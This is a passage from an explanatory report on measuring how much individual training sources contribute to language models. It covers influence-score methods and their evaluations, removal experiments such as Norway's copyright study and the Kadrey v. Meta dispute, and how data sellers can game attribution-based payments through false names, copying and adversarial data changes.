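Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and I is the identity matrix. Removing z shifts the weights by the learning rate times z's gradient. Each later step stretches or shrinks that shift by an amount that depends on the curvature at that step. The query's gradient at the end of the run converts the resulting shift into a change in loss.

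SOURCE simplifies this calculation by dividing the run into a few segments and treating each one as uniform. MAGIC works backwards through the developer's actual updates. In principle, both come closer to the true effect of removal, but Sindlinger and colleagues left them out of their experiments because the methods do not scale well to many queries.

### How large a model they can handle

Several of these methods now run on models with billions of weights. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied TRAK, LoGra, EK-FAC, TrackStar and SOURCE to a model with 4 billion weights, although they had trained it with LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added weights. Ran and colleagues scaled to 32 billion weights by using gradients from the output layer alone.

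The largest model size, 110 billion weights, comes from Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), who used their software library, *dattri-LLM*, to run gradient similarity, K-FAC and EK-FAC on a model that size with four high-end graphics processors. This run tested speed on 512 passages of 512 tokens each, or about 262,000 tokens. A corpus of a trillion tokens is nearly four million times larger. The largest model on which they checked accuracy by retraining had 7 billion weights.

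Secrecy is the more serious obstacle for the leading commercial models. Their developers publish neither the weights nor a full list of the training data, so outsiders cannot compute the gradients needed for influence scores. Each developer would therefore have to calculate the scores that determine how much it pays.

### Three ways to check a score

Researchers check scores by retraining on random subsets, by retrieving known documents, and by removing documents in a controlled way.

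In the first test, researchers draw many random subsets of the training data and train a model on each. They add up the scores of the examples in each subset to predict how that model will behave on a query. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual behavior is the *linear datamodeling score*. Computing it requires training many models, so it is practical only for small ones. The test also doesn't show whether a method can predict what would happen if one seller withdrew everything, which matters for payment, because a random half of the corpus still contains about half of each large seller's work.

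Retrieval tests require less computation. Researchers choose a fact that the model knows, identify the training documents that state it, and check whether those documents rank near the top by influence score. The weakness is that the model may not have learned the fact from every document that states it.

The usual baseline for influence methods is BM25, a keyword-search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. BM25 does not use the model, so it would give a document the same score even if the developer had never trained on it. If BM25 beats an influence method at retrieval, that is evidence against the influence method, but BM25 still does not measure how much a document contributed.

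Controlled removal comes closest to the definition of influence. Researchers delete the documents ranked most influential, retrain the model, and check whether the behaviour disappears. If it remains, either the ranking was wrong or the remaining data was enough for the model to learn it.

### A controlled evaluation

In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues combined retrieval with removal to identify more confidently which sentences had taught the model something. They trained GPT-2-type models from scratch on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text and studied four patterns of English grammar. For each pattern, they filtered out the sentences that showed it and trained a second model on the rest. They kept only the test items that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, because the removed sentences were probably responsible for the full model's correct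 answers on those items.

They then had gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC score a sample of 5 million sentences for each test item, and counted how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences showed the pattern. To isolate the pattern, they ranked sentences by the difference between their influence on the correct version of the test sentence and on an incorrect version, such as "The boy hurt herself". These are the percentages for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens:

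| Example of the pattern | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars" | 77 | 78 | 86 | Below K-FAC |
| "I'm not playing anymore" | 35 | 45 | 51 | Below K-FAC |
| "Which girls ran?" | 37 | 15 | 50 | About the same as K-FAC |
| "The boy hurt himself" | 12 | 20 | 30 | 100 |

BM25's perfect result probably owes something to the filter, which picked out sentences of the last type by looking for words like "himself".

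Many of K-FAC's misses were reasonable. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun, but it may help a model learn which pronoun goes with "boy". The sentences with the pattern also scored higher on average than the rest of the corpus in most combinations of pattern, method and amount of training data.

Facts were harder to trace. The researchers used pairs of names with a known relation, such as Warsaw and Poland, and added a model trained on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. For each fact that the full model had learned, they removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both names, along with many that mentioned only one. At best, 35 percent of the top ten sentences mentioned both names for the model trained on openly licensed text, and 26 percent for the Wikipedia model. Randomly chosen sentences would almost never mention both, so the methods do detect something.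 Still, at least 65 percent of the sentences that would have earned a payment did not contain the fact.

With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 66 percent of the top-ten texts mentioned only one of the two names, and 22 percent, including some of the same texts, were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to scaling every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text. If payments were based on these scores, a newspaper archive would be paid for its datelines.

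The removal results also raise the question of whether a fact has identifiable sources. Of the 601 facts with enough support in the openly licensed text, the full model knew roughly 113, and the filtered model lost only 52 of those. On Wikipedia, the filtered model lost 261 of about 660 known facts. More than half of the known facts survived in each case. Some may have survived because the filter missed some spellings of the names, or because the model guessed correctly on multiple-choice questions. But models probably piece many facts together from indirect evidence, which would leave no short list of documents to pay for.

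The test is easier than real attribution because it compares each correct sentence with an incorrect version, which real attribution doesn't have. Ranking by the correct sentence alone gave similar results for facts and for the patterns in "There are few cars" and "Which girls ran?", but was not good enough for the other two. The study also used fairly small models and a single random seed for each amount of data. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that mistaken influence scores could lead to unfair compensation.

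TrackStar did worse still in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026), by Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues. They trained a GPT-2-type model on Wikipedia abstracts, generated sentences with it, and used each method to find the ten passages it ranked as most influential for each sentence. Then they trained the model for one more step on those passages and measured how much the probability of the sentence changed. Random passages changed it by 8.8 percent, TrackStar's by 8.9 percent and BM25's by 57 percent.

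The paper's own method, DABGO, achieved 78 percent. It works in reverse, training the model towards and away from the generated sentence and then finding the training passages whose loss changes most. On literary texts, removing the passages DABGO chose and retraining the model raised the loss on the generated sentence more than removing those chosen by any other method, but limited resources restricted this test to four sentences. TrackStar also ran without its query-specific curvature correction, which may have worsened its results.

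### Repetition, and a choice of loss function

Newspapers and encyclopedias repeat one another, so an attribution method for a real corpus has to handle many documents that state the same fact. In October 2026, Yu and colleagues tested this by teaching a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model invented facts, such as the output of a made-up function, so that only their own documents could have been the source. They varied the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50, wording each one differently. For a fact with N documents, they counted how many of those documents were among the N highest-scoring ones.

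As N rose from 1 to 50, the success rate fell from about 90 percent to below 10 percent for TRAK and from 70 to 45 percent for EK-FAC. The other gradient-based methods never reached 35 percent. Adding irrelevant documents in the same format as the question reduced TRAK's success rate to almost zero. BM25 did well throughout because the invented names made the right documents easy to find. That advantage would shrink when many sellers write about the same people and places in the same words.

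Yu and colleagues traced the failure to two causes. A document's score is an average over all its tokens, but only a few of them carry the fact, so the irrelevant ones outweigh them. The standard loss function makes this worse by multiplying each token's gradient by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If p is 0.99, the token keeps only a hundredth of its gradient. As a result, documents that state a fact tend to score lower the better the model has learned it.

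They removed the 1 − p factor by switching the loss function to negative log-odds, and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In the hardest version of the test, the new loss function alone raised plain gradient similarity's success rate from 1 to 35 percent, and the two changes together raised it to 100 percent. Averaged over all the tests, the changes improved six methods by 35 to 72 percentage points.

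The new loss function also helped on an existing benchmark, where Yu and colleagues removed the top-ranked documents and retrained the model. A larger drop in factual accuracy means that the method chose more influential documents. With the most documents removed, the drop grew from 8 to 40 percent for TRAK. With both changes, it grew from 30 to 46 percent for EK-FAC and from 7 to 23 percent for gradient similarity.

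These results are encouraging for improving attribution, but they complicate contracts because a seller's share could depend heavily on the choice of loss function, which few sellers would know to ask about. The best number of tokens to count also differed between tasks, and a real corpus has no known correct attributions to help choose that number.

### Errors in following the training run

Unrolling does not assume that training reached a minimum, but its formula has to match the way the developer trained the model. Like the single-run Shapley method, most unrolling methods assume plain SGD, while developers usually train with AdamW. Deng and colleagues derived a formula for AdamW. To test this formula and the SGD one, they removed an example from one training step, repeated the rest of the run exactly, and recorded the change in loss. The table gives the rank correlation between the estimated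 and actual effects for two language models.

| Model | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The right formula roughly doubles the correlation in most rows, but the learning rate matters about as much for the Llama model. Most of the remaining error comes from the straight-line approximation at each step, which gets worse as the steps get larger. The errors also build up over the rest of the run, so the estimates should be least reliable for text that the model saw early in a long run, and no seller controls the order of the data.

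Some of the best accuracy figures come from very short runs. Liu and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.845 for the AdamW formula and 0.833 for MAGIC on GPT-2, but they trained an existing model further on just 512 passages in batches of 32, or 16 updates. They also held everything else in the run fixed, so the figures describe a passage's effect on one particular run and don't show what would have happened with a different seed.

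### Disagreement between methods

If the true effects are unknown, agreement between methods could offer some reassurance. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, checked whether 12 methods agree. They sorted the methods into four families, which rely on gradients, the model's internal states, separate text-comparison models, or shared words. They fine-tuned seven models of 0.6 to 8 billion weights on five datasets, and used every method to score 1,000 documents for each combination of model and dataset.

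Methods from different families ranked the documents very differently. The correlation between the gradient-based methods and those using text-comparison models was negligible. Even within the gradient family, adding a curvature correction changed the overall ranking almost completely. The pattern barely changed from one model to another, so the choice of model probably doesn't explain it.

A less demanding test gave better results. Schoenegger and Roth used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Within a family of methods, the predictions were often right more than 75 percent of the time. Across families, only the combination of shared words and text-comparison models exceeded 65 percent. However, they fitted the prediction separately for each query, and it could succeed by reversing the other method's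 ranking. So even when two methods predict each other well, payments based on them can go to different sellers.

Methods can disagree without all being wrong, since each may pick up a different kind of connection between a document and an output. But the disagreement gives both sides room to choose, and Schoenegger and Roth warn that people acting in bad faith could select whichever method supports their claim. A contract that sets payment "according to influence" without naming the method, the loss function and the model checkpoint leaves most of the price undecided.

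### When removal does not do what the score predicts

The formula predicts the effect of removing training examples. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* during fine-tuning, a later stage of training on example questions and answers. They studied the general habit of declining to answer questions that have no reliable answer. They selected the 2.5 percent of examples that, according to EK-FAC, encouraged this habit most and the 2.5 percent that discouraged it most. They then retrained four models, of 1 to 7 billion weights, with these examples either deleted or counted twice.

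The results were weak and inconsistent, and sometimes the opposite of what was predicted. Changing how much weight the examples had did not steadily increase the effect. Yet when Luo and colleagues kept the same questions and rewrote the answers to encourage or discourage the habit, the models' behaviour changed far more than when they rewrote randomly chosen examples. EK-FAC had identified examples where a different answer would matter, but not examples whose presence accounted for the habit.

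This fits poorly with Yu and colleagues' benchmark, where the model lost much of its factual accuracy after they removed the documents EK-FAC ranked highest. The difference may come from the kind of behaviour tested. A particular fact can depend on a limited number of documents, while thousands of examples might teach a model when to decline a question, so deleting some leaves plenty of others. If so, influence scores should be more trustworthy for specific facts than for style, reasoning or general fluency, but those may account for much of a large archive's value.

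### Ranking, grouping or money

Influence scores can reasonably be used to shortlist documents or sources for further checking. Someone who wants to know where an output came from could use them to choose a few hundred documents to read, and a developer could use them to decide which sources to test in a removal experiment. In both cases, a false lead wastes only time. A keyword search such as BM25 is worth running too, since it takes little compute and often finds documents that the influence methods miss.

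Using the scores to sort archives into rough groups is harder to justify. Adding up scores over many documents and outputs cancels some of the random error, and the averages in the grammar experiments were more reliable than the individual rankings. That might be enough to separate archives clearly connected to medical answers, for example, from archives with no connection. But adding up scores does not cancel a bias that affects a whole archive, such as scoring short items too high. None of these experiments totalled the scores by owner and compared the totals with what each owner's data contributed.

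Most tests of influence scores compare only rankings, so they don't show whether the scores can be used to divide money. Suppose three sellers have total scores of 1, 2 and 3. Dividing a royalty in proportion to the scores gives them 17, 33 and 50 percent. Squaring the scores leaves the ranking unchanged but makes the shares 7, 29 and 64 percent. Neither a rank correlation nor a count of correct documents in the top ten can distinguish between these two divisions. Before paying in proportion to influence scores, a developer would have to retrain the model with whole sources removed and measure how many points of score correspond to a given loss of performance.

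## What happens to a model when a whole source is left out

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued Meta for training its Llama language models on pirated copies of their books. Meta argued in part that no single book had made any difference. According to an April 2025 Vanity Fair report quoted by nickmvincent, who writes online about the value of data, one of Meta's expert witnesses put the effect of a single book on standard benchmarks at less than 0.06 percent, "a meaningless change no different from noise". Meta's *Reply in Support of Its Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) calls any one book's contribution "infinitesimally small and negligible", and concludes that the plaintiffs' books are worth too little as training data for a licensing market to form.

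The quotation does not make clear how the expert arrived at 0.06 percent. Lucas Beyer, an AI researcher, objected at the time that such a number means little without knowing the size of the model, the length of training, the exact benchmarks and especially the variation between runs. If two runs on identical data can differ by 0.06 percent, the test could not have detected a smaller effect from the book.

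The direct way to get such a figure is a *removal experiment*, which measures a source's leave-one-out value by retraining the model without it, using the same design and settings. This requires an extra training run for every source, and several more if the developer wants to average out the noise. To save computing power, researchers often take a model that has never seen the source and train it a little further with the source added.

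### One book and all the books

A diminishing-returns curve shows how a book can be worth almost nothing when books are worth a lot. Suppose a developer has 100 billion tokens of text, a fifth of which comes from 200,000 books of 100,000 tokens each. All the text is equally useful. The model's error rate on some test depends on D, the amount of text in billions of tokens:

error = 40 × (D / 100)^(−0.3)

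Trained on the full corpus, the model gets 40 percent of the questions wrong. The exponent of 0.3 is at the low end of the range Oderinwale and Kazlauskas give for real models.

| Text removed | Rise in error (points) | Sum of the rises from removing each book-sized piece alone |
|---|---|---|
| One book | 0.000012 | 0.000012 |
| All 200,000 books | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Four fifths of the corpus, or as much text as 800,000 books | 24.8 | 9.6 |

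Each of the 200,000 books has a tiny value mostly because there are so many of them. Their separate values add up to 2.4 of the 2.8 points lost. Redundancy accounts for the other 0.4, since the remaining text partly substitutes for whatever the developer removes. Redundancy accounts for more of the loss when the group is larger. When the developer removes four fifths of the corpus, the separate values add up to only 39 percent of the loss.

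The 0.06 percent figure is therefore compatible with almost any value for books as a whole. If it means percentage points, the book in this example is worth 5,000 times less than that, and a book worth nothing would also fall below the figure. If 200,000 books were each worth just under 0.06 points, they would add up to nearly 12,000 points, which is impossible on a scale of 100, so the figure places no useful limit on the total.

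More training runs would not make it practical to measure one book's effect. If the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of 0.06 points, the developer would need about 200 million runs with the book and another 200 million without it to get a standard error half the size of the effect. One run with all the books and one with none would be enough to detect their combined effect.

Meta had tested books as a group. According to dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology site that covered the court documents, adding science, technology and fiction books to Llama's training data improved its result on BoolQ, a set of 15,942 yes/no questions, by 4.5 percent. Adding only fiction improved it by 6 percent. On SIQA, a test of common sense about social situations, the gain was 5.5 percent. These gains are 75 to 100 times the maximum that Meta's expert gave for one book. The larger gain from fiction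 alone is odd. It could be noise, or the other books may have taken up training time that would have been better spent on fiction.

Meta's staff also behaved as if books mattered. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), which decided the training claim in Meta's favour, describes books as "especially valuable training data". Books are long, consistent and well written, so they help a model keep track of long passages. One employee wrote that the "best resources we can think of are definitely books", and Meta's head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on licences. This evidence is about books as a group, so it doesn't contradict what the expert said about a single book.

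### Norway's experiment

In late 2023, Norwegian publishers' organisations asked their government for compensation if AI developers used their material. The Ministry of Culture and Equality responded by instructing the National Library to produce evidence for a compensation scheme. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting study, which used 17 models of 7 billion weights each and 270,000 GPU-hours.

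The library has digitised almost every book in Norwegian and about 85 percent of the country's newspapers. The researchers built a base corpus of 40 billion words from web pages, Wikipedia, computer code, government reports and works in the public domain. An extended corpus of 82 billion words added 18 billion words of books and 9 billion words of newspapers that publishers control. The researchers trained one model from scratch on each corpus for the same number of steps, so the base model went through its data about three times and the extended model about twice. The comparison is therefore between adding new text and repeating old text. It does not perfectly isolate the effect of the books and newspapers, because the extended corpus also gained some 16 billion words from other sources when the researchers added more foreign text to keep the balance between languages the same.

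Training a model from scratch took about 50,000 GPU-hours, too much to repeat for every type of text. So the researchers trained nine copies of the finished base model for 10,000 more steps, each on a different selection of books and newspapers. Each run took 4,800 to 9,100 GPU-hours. They scored all the models on 28 tasks in Norwegian, including translation, summarising and general knowledge.

| Text added to the base corpus | Average change in score (percent) |
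|---|---|
| Everything (extended model, from scratch) | +6.73 |
| Nonfiction books and newspapers | +6.52 |
| Newspapers | +6.37 |
| Books originally in Norwegian, and newspapers | +5.51 |
| Nonfiction books | +3.22 |
| Fiction books | −1.40 |

These results show, with real data, the overlap that the two invented newspapers illustrated earlier. Nonfiction adds 3.22 percent by itself but only 0.15 percent to a model that already has newspapers. Newspapers add 6.37 percent by themselves and 3.30 percent on top of nonfiction. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of about 4.8 for newspapers and 1.7 for nonfiction. Nonfiction publishers could ask for payment based on 3.22 percent, and a ministry could offer payment based on 0.15 percent, with both citing the same three measurements.

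Some of that overlap may come from the design of the experiment. Every selection got 10,000 steps, so newspapers and nonfiction shared those steps when they were combined. The base model got no extra steps. If 10,000 more steps on the old data would have improved it, every figure in the table except the first is too high by that amount. Correcting for this would make fiction look worse and the overlap smaller. The researchers also trained only one model on each selection, so the small differences may be due to chance.

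Fiction's negative score depends as much on the tests as on the novels. The model with added fiction produced the most varied writing, but most of the 28 tasks test facts, comprehension or correct grammar. De la Rosa and colleagues call for new tests of creative writing and plot understanding. Meta's fiction experiment had a strongly positive result on BoolQ, an English reading test. A scheme that paid by Norway's averages would pay novelists nothing, but a developer selling a tool for writing stories might value the same books above everything else.

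The advantage of publishers' text nearly vanished when the researchers started from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mainly on English, instead of from random weights. A model that has already learned from so much text may gain little from more of it, or Mistral's developer may have already used similar material. Mistral has not disclosed its training data, so the experiment cannot show which explanation is right. If the second is, publishers' text would appear to have little value because the developer already had some of it.

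After seeing the results, some rights holders disputed the agreements under which the library had planned to release its models. The researchers removed about a billion words of newspapers from the base corpus and trained replacement models. These performed as well as the originals, even though newspapers had given one of the largest gains of any type of text.

### When websites opt out

Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask particular crawlers to stay out, and since 2023 many large publishers have used it to block AI companies. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) measured the *data compliance gap*, which is what a developer loses by respecting these requests. They started with FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, and removed every site that, as of January 2025, blocked at least one of a list of AI crawlers. This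 removed 8 percent of the tokens. They then trained models of 1.5 billion weights from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens from either the full or the filtered collection.

The model trained on the full collection averaged 42.5 percent on ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, and the model trained without the opted-out text averaged 42.8 percent. When the researchers also removed 1,158 news publishers, another 4 percent of the text, the average was 42.6 percent. They found no drop even on questions about political claims and facts that change over time, where news should help most.

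The averages are quite noisy. On Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, the model with less data scored 57.5 and the other scored 52.2. There is no obvious reason why blocking publishers would improve a model's grasp of pronouns. Without that test, the order reverses, with averages of 41.4 for the full collection and 41.1 for the restricted one. The results support Fan and colleagues' conclusion that the general gap is close to zero, but they could not reveal a gap of a few tenths of a point.

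Newspapers mattered a lot in Norway and little in Fan and colleagues' experiments, probably in part because English web text is plentiful. Each of Fan and colleagues' models was trained on the same number of tokens, so other pages replaced the missing ones. The Norwegian base model had no extra text to fill the gap and was already on its third pass through its corpus. Removing a source measures how easily a developer can replace it, which depends on the language and the subject.

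Another reason is that other sites republish articles. Before the filtering, 0.354 percent of the documents in the collection shared a run of 50 consecutive words or tokens with a page from the New York Times website. Afterwards, 0.267 percent still did, and inspection showed that many of these were copies of articles on other sites. A removal experiment measures only the effect of losing the newspaper's own website. Reporting that other sites have copied or paraphrased therefore counts as replaceable, even though it would not exist without the newspaper.

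Specialised knowledge gave a different result. Fan and colleagues took models that had trained only on permitted data and continued training them with the blocked medical sites put back. For comparison, they also continued the training on permitted data alone, for the same number of tokens. The table gives the scores without and with the medical sites:

| Training in total | PubMedQA (medical research) | Public health and science facts |
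|---|---|---|
| 100 billion tokens | 57.4 without, 57.0 with | 41.5 without, 42.1 with |
| 1.7 trillion tokens | 61.4 without, 63.0 with | 44.5 without, 46.9 with |

In the longer run, adding the medical sites raised both scores more than adding news sites or mathematics and science sites did, which suggests a real effect. Adding the blocked news sites had no consistent effect on performance on questions about news. Fan and colleagues also found that the models trained on permitted data did worse at recalling facts from tables and lists, and at resisting false statements written to mislead them.

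### Books that a model remembers

A removal experiment requires control over training, which outsiders do not have for commercial models. In *Cloze Encounters*, Jia and Nagaraj (2025) studied GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini without retraining them. They compared books in Books3, a collection of pirated books that was part of the Pile, with books that its compiler had left out. For each book, they gave the models a "name cloze" task, which is to fill in a character's name that has been blanked out of a passage.

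Simply comparing books in Books3 with other books would mislead, because those in Books3 may be better known. A model could have learned the characters of a famous novel from reviews and study guides. Jia and Nagaraj therefore use an *instrumental variable*, something that affects whether a book is in Books3 but is otherwise unconnected to how well a model recalls it. Differences in recall that follow this variable can then be attributed to Books3 itself. Across 12,916 books, the models filled in the names more accurately when the book was in Books3, and the effect was larger for less popular books.

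Matthew Sag, the law professor whose brief supports OpenAI, objects that the task measures recall, not general performance. He is right for the purpose of setting a price. Knowing a minor character's name does not help a model write an email or answer a medical question. A developer might even prefer a model that recalls fewer such details, since verbatim memory creates legal risk. The study is better evidence that the books, or copies of their text, were in the models' training data than of how much value they added.

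But recall is valuable to some customers. Someone who asks a chatbot about an obscure novel benefits from a model that has learned from it, and that knowledge is hard to replace from other sources. Fan and colleagues looked for a similar effect with 1,000 questions on facts from New York Times articles. The model trained on the full collection answered 28.9 percent correctly, and the one trained without the blocked sites answered 27.5 percent correctly. The difference of 14 questions could be due to chance.

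The Books3 design avoids one of the problems with Meta's figure. One book's effect on a general benchmark is too small to distinguish from noise, but its effect on questions about that same book can be large enough to detect, especially after averaging over thousands of books. However, performance on these questions is less relevant to the developer's revenue than performance on a general benchmark.

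### Predicting large models from small ones

Developers will use smaller or shorter trial runs to price one archive, rather than train a full-sized model twice. These runs can give a wrong estimate of a source's value, just as the proxy models used for Shapley values can.

A developer that had stopped at 100 billion tokens would have concluded that the medical sites were worth roughly nothing, whereas the longer run showed gains of 1.6 and 2.4 points. The model in the longer run started from a better position and also saw more of the restored text, because its final stage was 100 billion tokens instead of 10 billion. Whatever the reason for the gains, a price based on the short trial would have underpaid the sellers.

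Norway's results point in the opposite direction. The publishers' text was worth more than 6 percent in a model trained from scratch, and very little in one that began from Mistral's weights. The gap also narrowed after the researchers used nearly 5,000 written examples to train the models to follow instructions. Commercial chatbots get far more of this training than the Norwegian models did, so a trial that skipped it could lead buyers to overpay the sellers.

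Neither study tested the same source at several model sizes. Fan and colleagues leave open whether the compliance gap changes in larger models, and de la Rosa and colleagues recommend looking for sizes at which the effect of copyrighted material shifts. Until someone runs such tests, a trial run is most believable when the model is trained the same way as the final product, with the same starting weights and later tuning. Running the trial at two sizes would at least show whether the source's value grows or shrinks with model size.

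### Which group to value

Removing a whole group of texts from the training data can show whether that category matters to a given model on given tests. It also estimates what the developer would lose if every owner in the group withheld their work at once, which cannot be calculated by adding up the values of single books. The results do not show how to divide the money within the group. Norway's figures, for example, measure only the combined contribution of newspapers, so they cannot be used to work out each newspaper's share.

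nickmvincent argues that no technical method can decide where one group of creators ends and another begins, because the right group size depends on how well the creators can organise and bargain together. The 0.06 percent figure assumes that every author acts alone. At the other extreme, a coalition of everyone who ever created data could claim credit for all of the model's performance. nickmvincent thinks both assumptions are unrealistic and would rather see values calculated for industries, companies and groups of companies.

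Meta says in its filing that large news publishers and platforms such as Reddit can supply a great deal of text under one agreement, while the same volume of trade books might require thousands of negotiations. A news article and a chapter of a novel may each add no measurable value to a model, but the newspaper's owner can sell decades of articles at once, while the novelist has only a handful of books.

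This leaves Meta with a better argument than the one about noise, which is that a separate deal with each author would cost more than the book is worth. In the example of the 200,000 books, if a point of accuracy is worth $10 million to the developer, the books together are worth about $28 million. Divided equally, that is $138 per book, and an hour of a lawyer's time could easily cost that much.

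## How data sellers can inflate their measured contribution

A seller that expects to be paid by score has a reason to arrange its data to suit the measurement, unlike the publishers in these removal experiments, who were not going to be paid by the result. It can enter its archive under several names, send the same articles twice, have a language model paraphrase them, or favour articles that resemble the developer's test questions. Economists call it *false-name manipulation* when a seller raises its total payment by appearing as several sellers or by submitting copies.

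Burnat and Davidson (2026) point out in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* that research on data valuation usually starts from a fixed dataset and set of owners. In a market, however, sellers choose how to divide the data and whose name to put on it.

### How a half becomes two thirds

Suppose a developer uses Shapley value to divide $900,000 between two sellers of a translation dataset. Seller A has the English texts and seller B has the French versions. Neither set is useful without the other, so each seller gets half, or $450,000.

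A then moves part of its archive, the index that matches each English sentence to its French version, into a separate company. The developer needs all three of A's texts, A's index and B's texts, so whichever is added last gets all the credit. Each is last in a third of the possible orders, so the payment for each is $300,000. A now collects $600,000 in total and B's payment falls to $300,000, although the developer has the same data as before.

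If the archives are interchangeable, A can copy its archive instead of splitting it. *A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2019), which proposes a market that auctions data to buyers, gives the example of two sellers with identical data. Whichever seller is counted first gets all the credit, and each is first half the time, so each gets half. If A enters a copy under another name, each of the three identical entries gets a third, and A again collects two thirds. Copying also raised A's payment in the earlier newspaper example, from $5.5 million to $7 million, although the two archives overlapped only partly.

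Splitting can also reduce a seller's share. Suppose A's two files can replace each other, and the developer needs B's archive plus either one. B then completes the set in four of the six orders in which the three can be added, so splitting cuts A's share from a half to a third. A seller therefore has to know something about how its data combines with other sellers' data. A translation company can easily meet this requirement, because it knows that its index is useless without the texts.

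### The theorem on false names

Burnat and Davidson prove that no payment rule can do both of these things for every group of sellers:

- pay each reported name exactly its Shapley value;
- guarantee that no seller can raise its total payment by replacing one name with several.

The translation example is essentially the proof. Any rule that pays exact Shapley values must pay A half when there are two names. After the split, it must treat the three names as three sellers and pay each a third. A then receives two thirds, so the rule does not give the guarantee. The theorem holds even if more data never makes a model worse and the utility function takes only the values 0 and 1.

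One counterexample is enough because the theorem is about what a rule can guarantee. It doesn't establish how often sellers would profit from splitting in practice. A guarantee may still be possible with rules that depart from exact Shapley values, or in markets where the seller behind each name is known.

The gain grows with the number of sellers. If n sellers are all necessary, each gets 1/n of the money. When one of them splits into k necessary parts there are n + k − 1 names, and that seller collects k/(n + k − 1). Dividing this by 1/n gives the multiple by which its payment has grown:

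gain = nk / (n + k − 1)

| Honest sellers (n) | 2 names | 3 names | 10 names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.50 | 1.82 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 2.50 | 5.26 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 2.94 | 9.17 |

The same formula applies to sellers with identical data, where k counts the original and its copies.

Each extra name adds less to the seller's payout, so a cost per name will eventually stop the seller from adding more, but that cost may have to be high. With ten necessary sellers sharing $1 million, an honest seller gets $100,000 and a second name adds about $82,000. If every extra name costs $20,000 in fees and paperwork, the seller does best with 12 names, collecting about $571,000, or $351,000 after paying for the extra names. A registration fee large enough to deter even the first split would take most of an honest seller's income.

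Few datasets are strictly necessary, but splitting a dataset can raise its total value even when it isn't. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* introduces the term *shell-company attack* for dividing data among subsidiaries to do this. It proves that the attack raises the data's total value on average if each new batch adds less than the one before, by a shrinking margin. Suppose the first batch adds 6 points, the second 3, the third 1.5 and the fourth 0.75, and two newspapers hold two batches each. Each newspaper's Shapley value is 5.625. If one registers its batches under separate names, its total rises to 6 and the other's falls to 5.25.

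Burnat and Davidson measured gains much larger than 7 percent. They gave eight sellers 60 examples each and trained a simple classifier. Splitting one seller's data among two, three and four names multiplied its payment by 1.37, 1.60 and 1.78. The formula for strictly necessary data gives higher multiples of 1.78, 2.40 and 2.91. Copying examples across false names multiplied the payment by 1.74.

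### Altering the data

False names matter less if the developer adds up influence scores, because splitting an archive does not change the sum of its documents' scores. But a second copy of a document gets about the same score as the first, so copying every document could nearly double the owner's total unless the developer removes duplicates or the repetition changes the model much. Exact duplicates are easy to remove, so a dishonest seller has a reason to alter the data in less obvious ways.

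*Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of how sellers can alter data to inflate their measured contribution. It assumes that a developer periodically retrains its model on mostly the same data. For each test example, the developer is assumed to pay a fixed amount for each of the 100 most influential training examples. The dishonest seller cannot see the training data or the scores, but can learn from the previous round.

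In the *shadow attack*, the seller knows what sort of data the developer uses and trains imitation models to find small changes that would raise its data's attribution scores. In the *outlier attack*, the seller needs only to query the developer's existing model. Attribution methods tend to give unusual examples high scores, so the seller looks for small changes that make ordinary examples harder for the model to predict.

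The shadow attack raised the seller's payment to between 2.06 and 4.56 times the honest amount, and the outlier attack raised it to between 1.85 and 6.43 times. Random changes of the same size had little effect in two of three image tests and raised the payment by about a third in the other, so most of the gain came from choosing the changes carefully.

Most of the tests used image classifiers. In the one text test, the seller supplied 20 of the 6,274 passages used to train a small language model on Shakespeare, and its share of the payments rose from 0.35 to 0.92 percent. The attacks worked against influence functions, TRAK and Data Shapley, though not all on the same task. The exact multiples can't be assumed to hold for a large language model. The outlier attack exploits a more general weakness, since any payment rule that rewards unusual examples gives sellers a reason to manufacture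 them.

Later attacks target models that several organisations train together. In *federated learning*, each participant keeps its data, trains a copy of the model on it, and sends only the resulting changes in the weights to a coordinator. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack in which one participant adds a few synthetic examples in categories that its own data lacks. The examples are designed to produce weight changes similar to those of other participants. The attacker's measured contribution rose consistently, and most honest participants' shares fell. The model's accuracy stayed about the same, so a developer that checks only whether the model still works would miss the attack. Defences that look for abnormal changes also failed to detect it.

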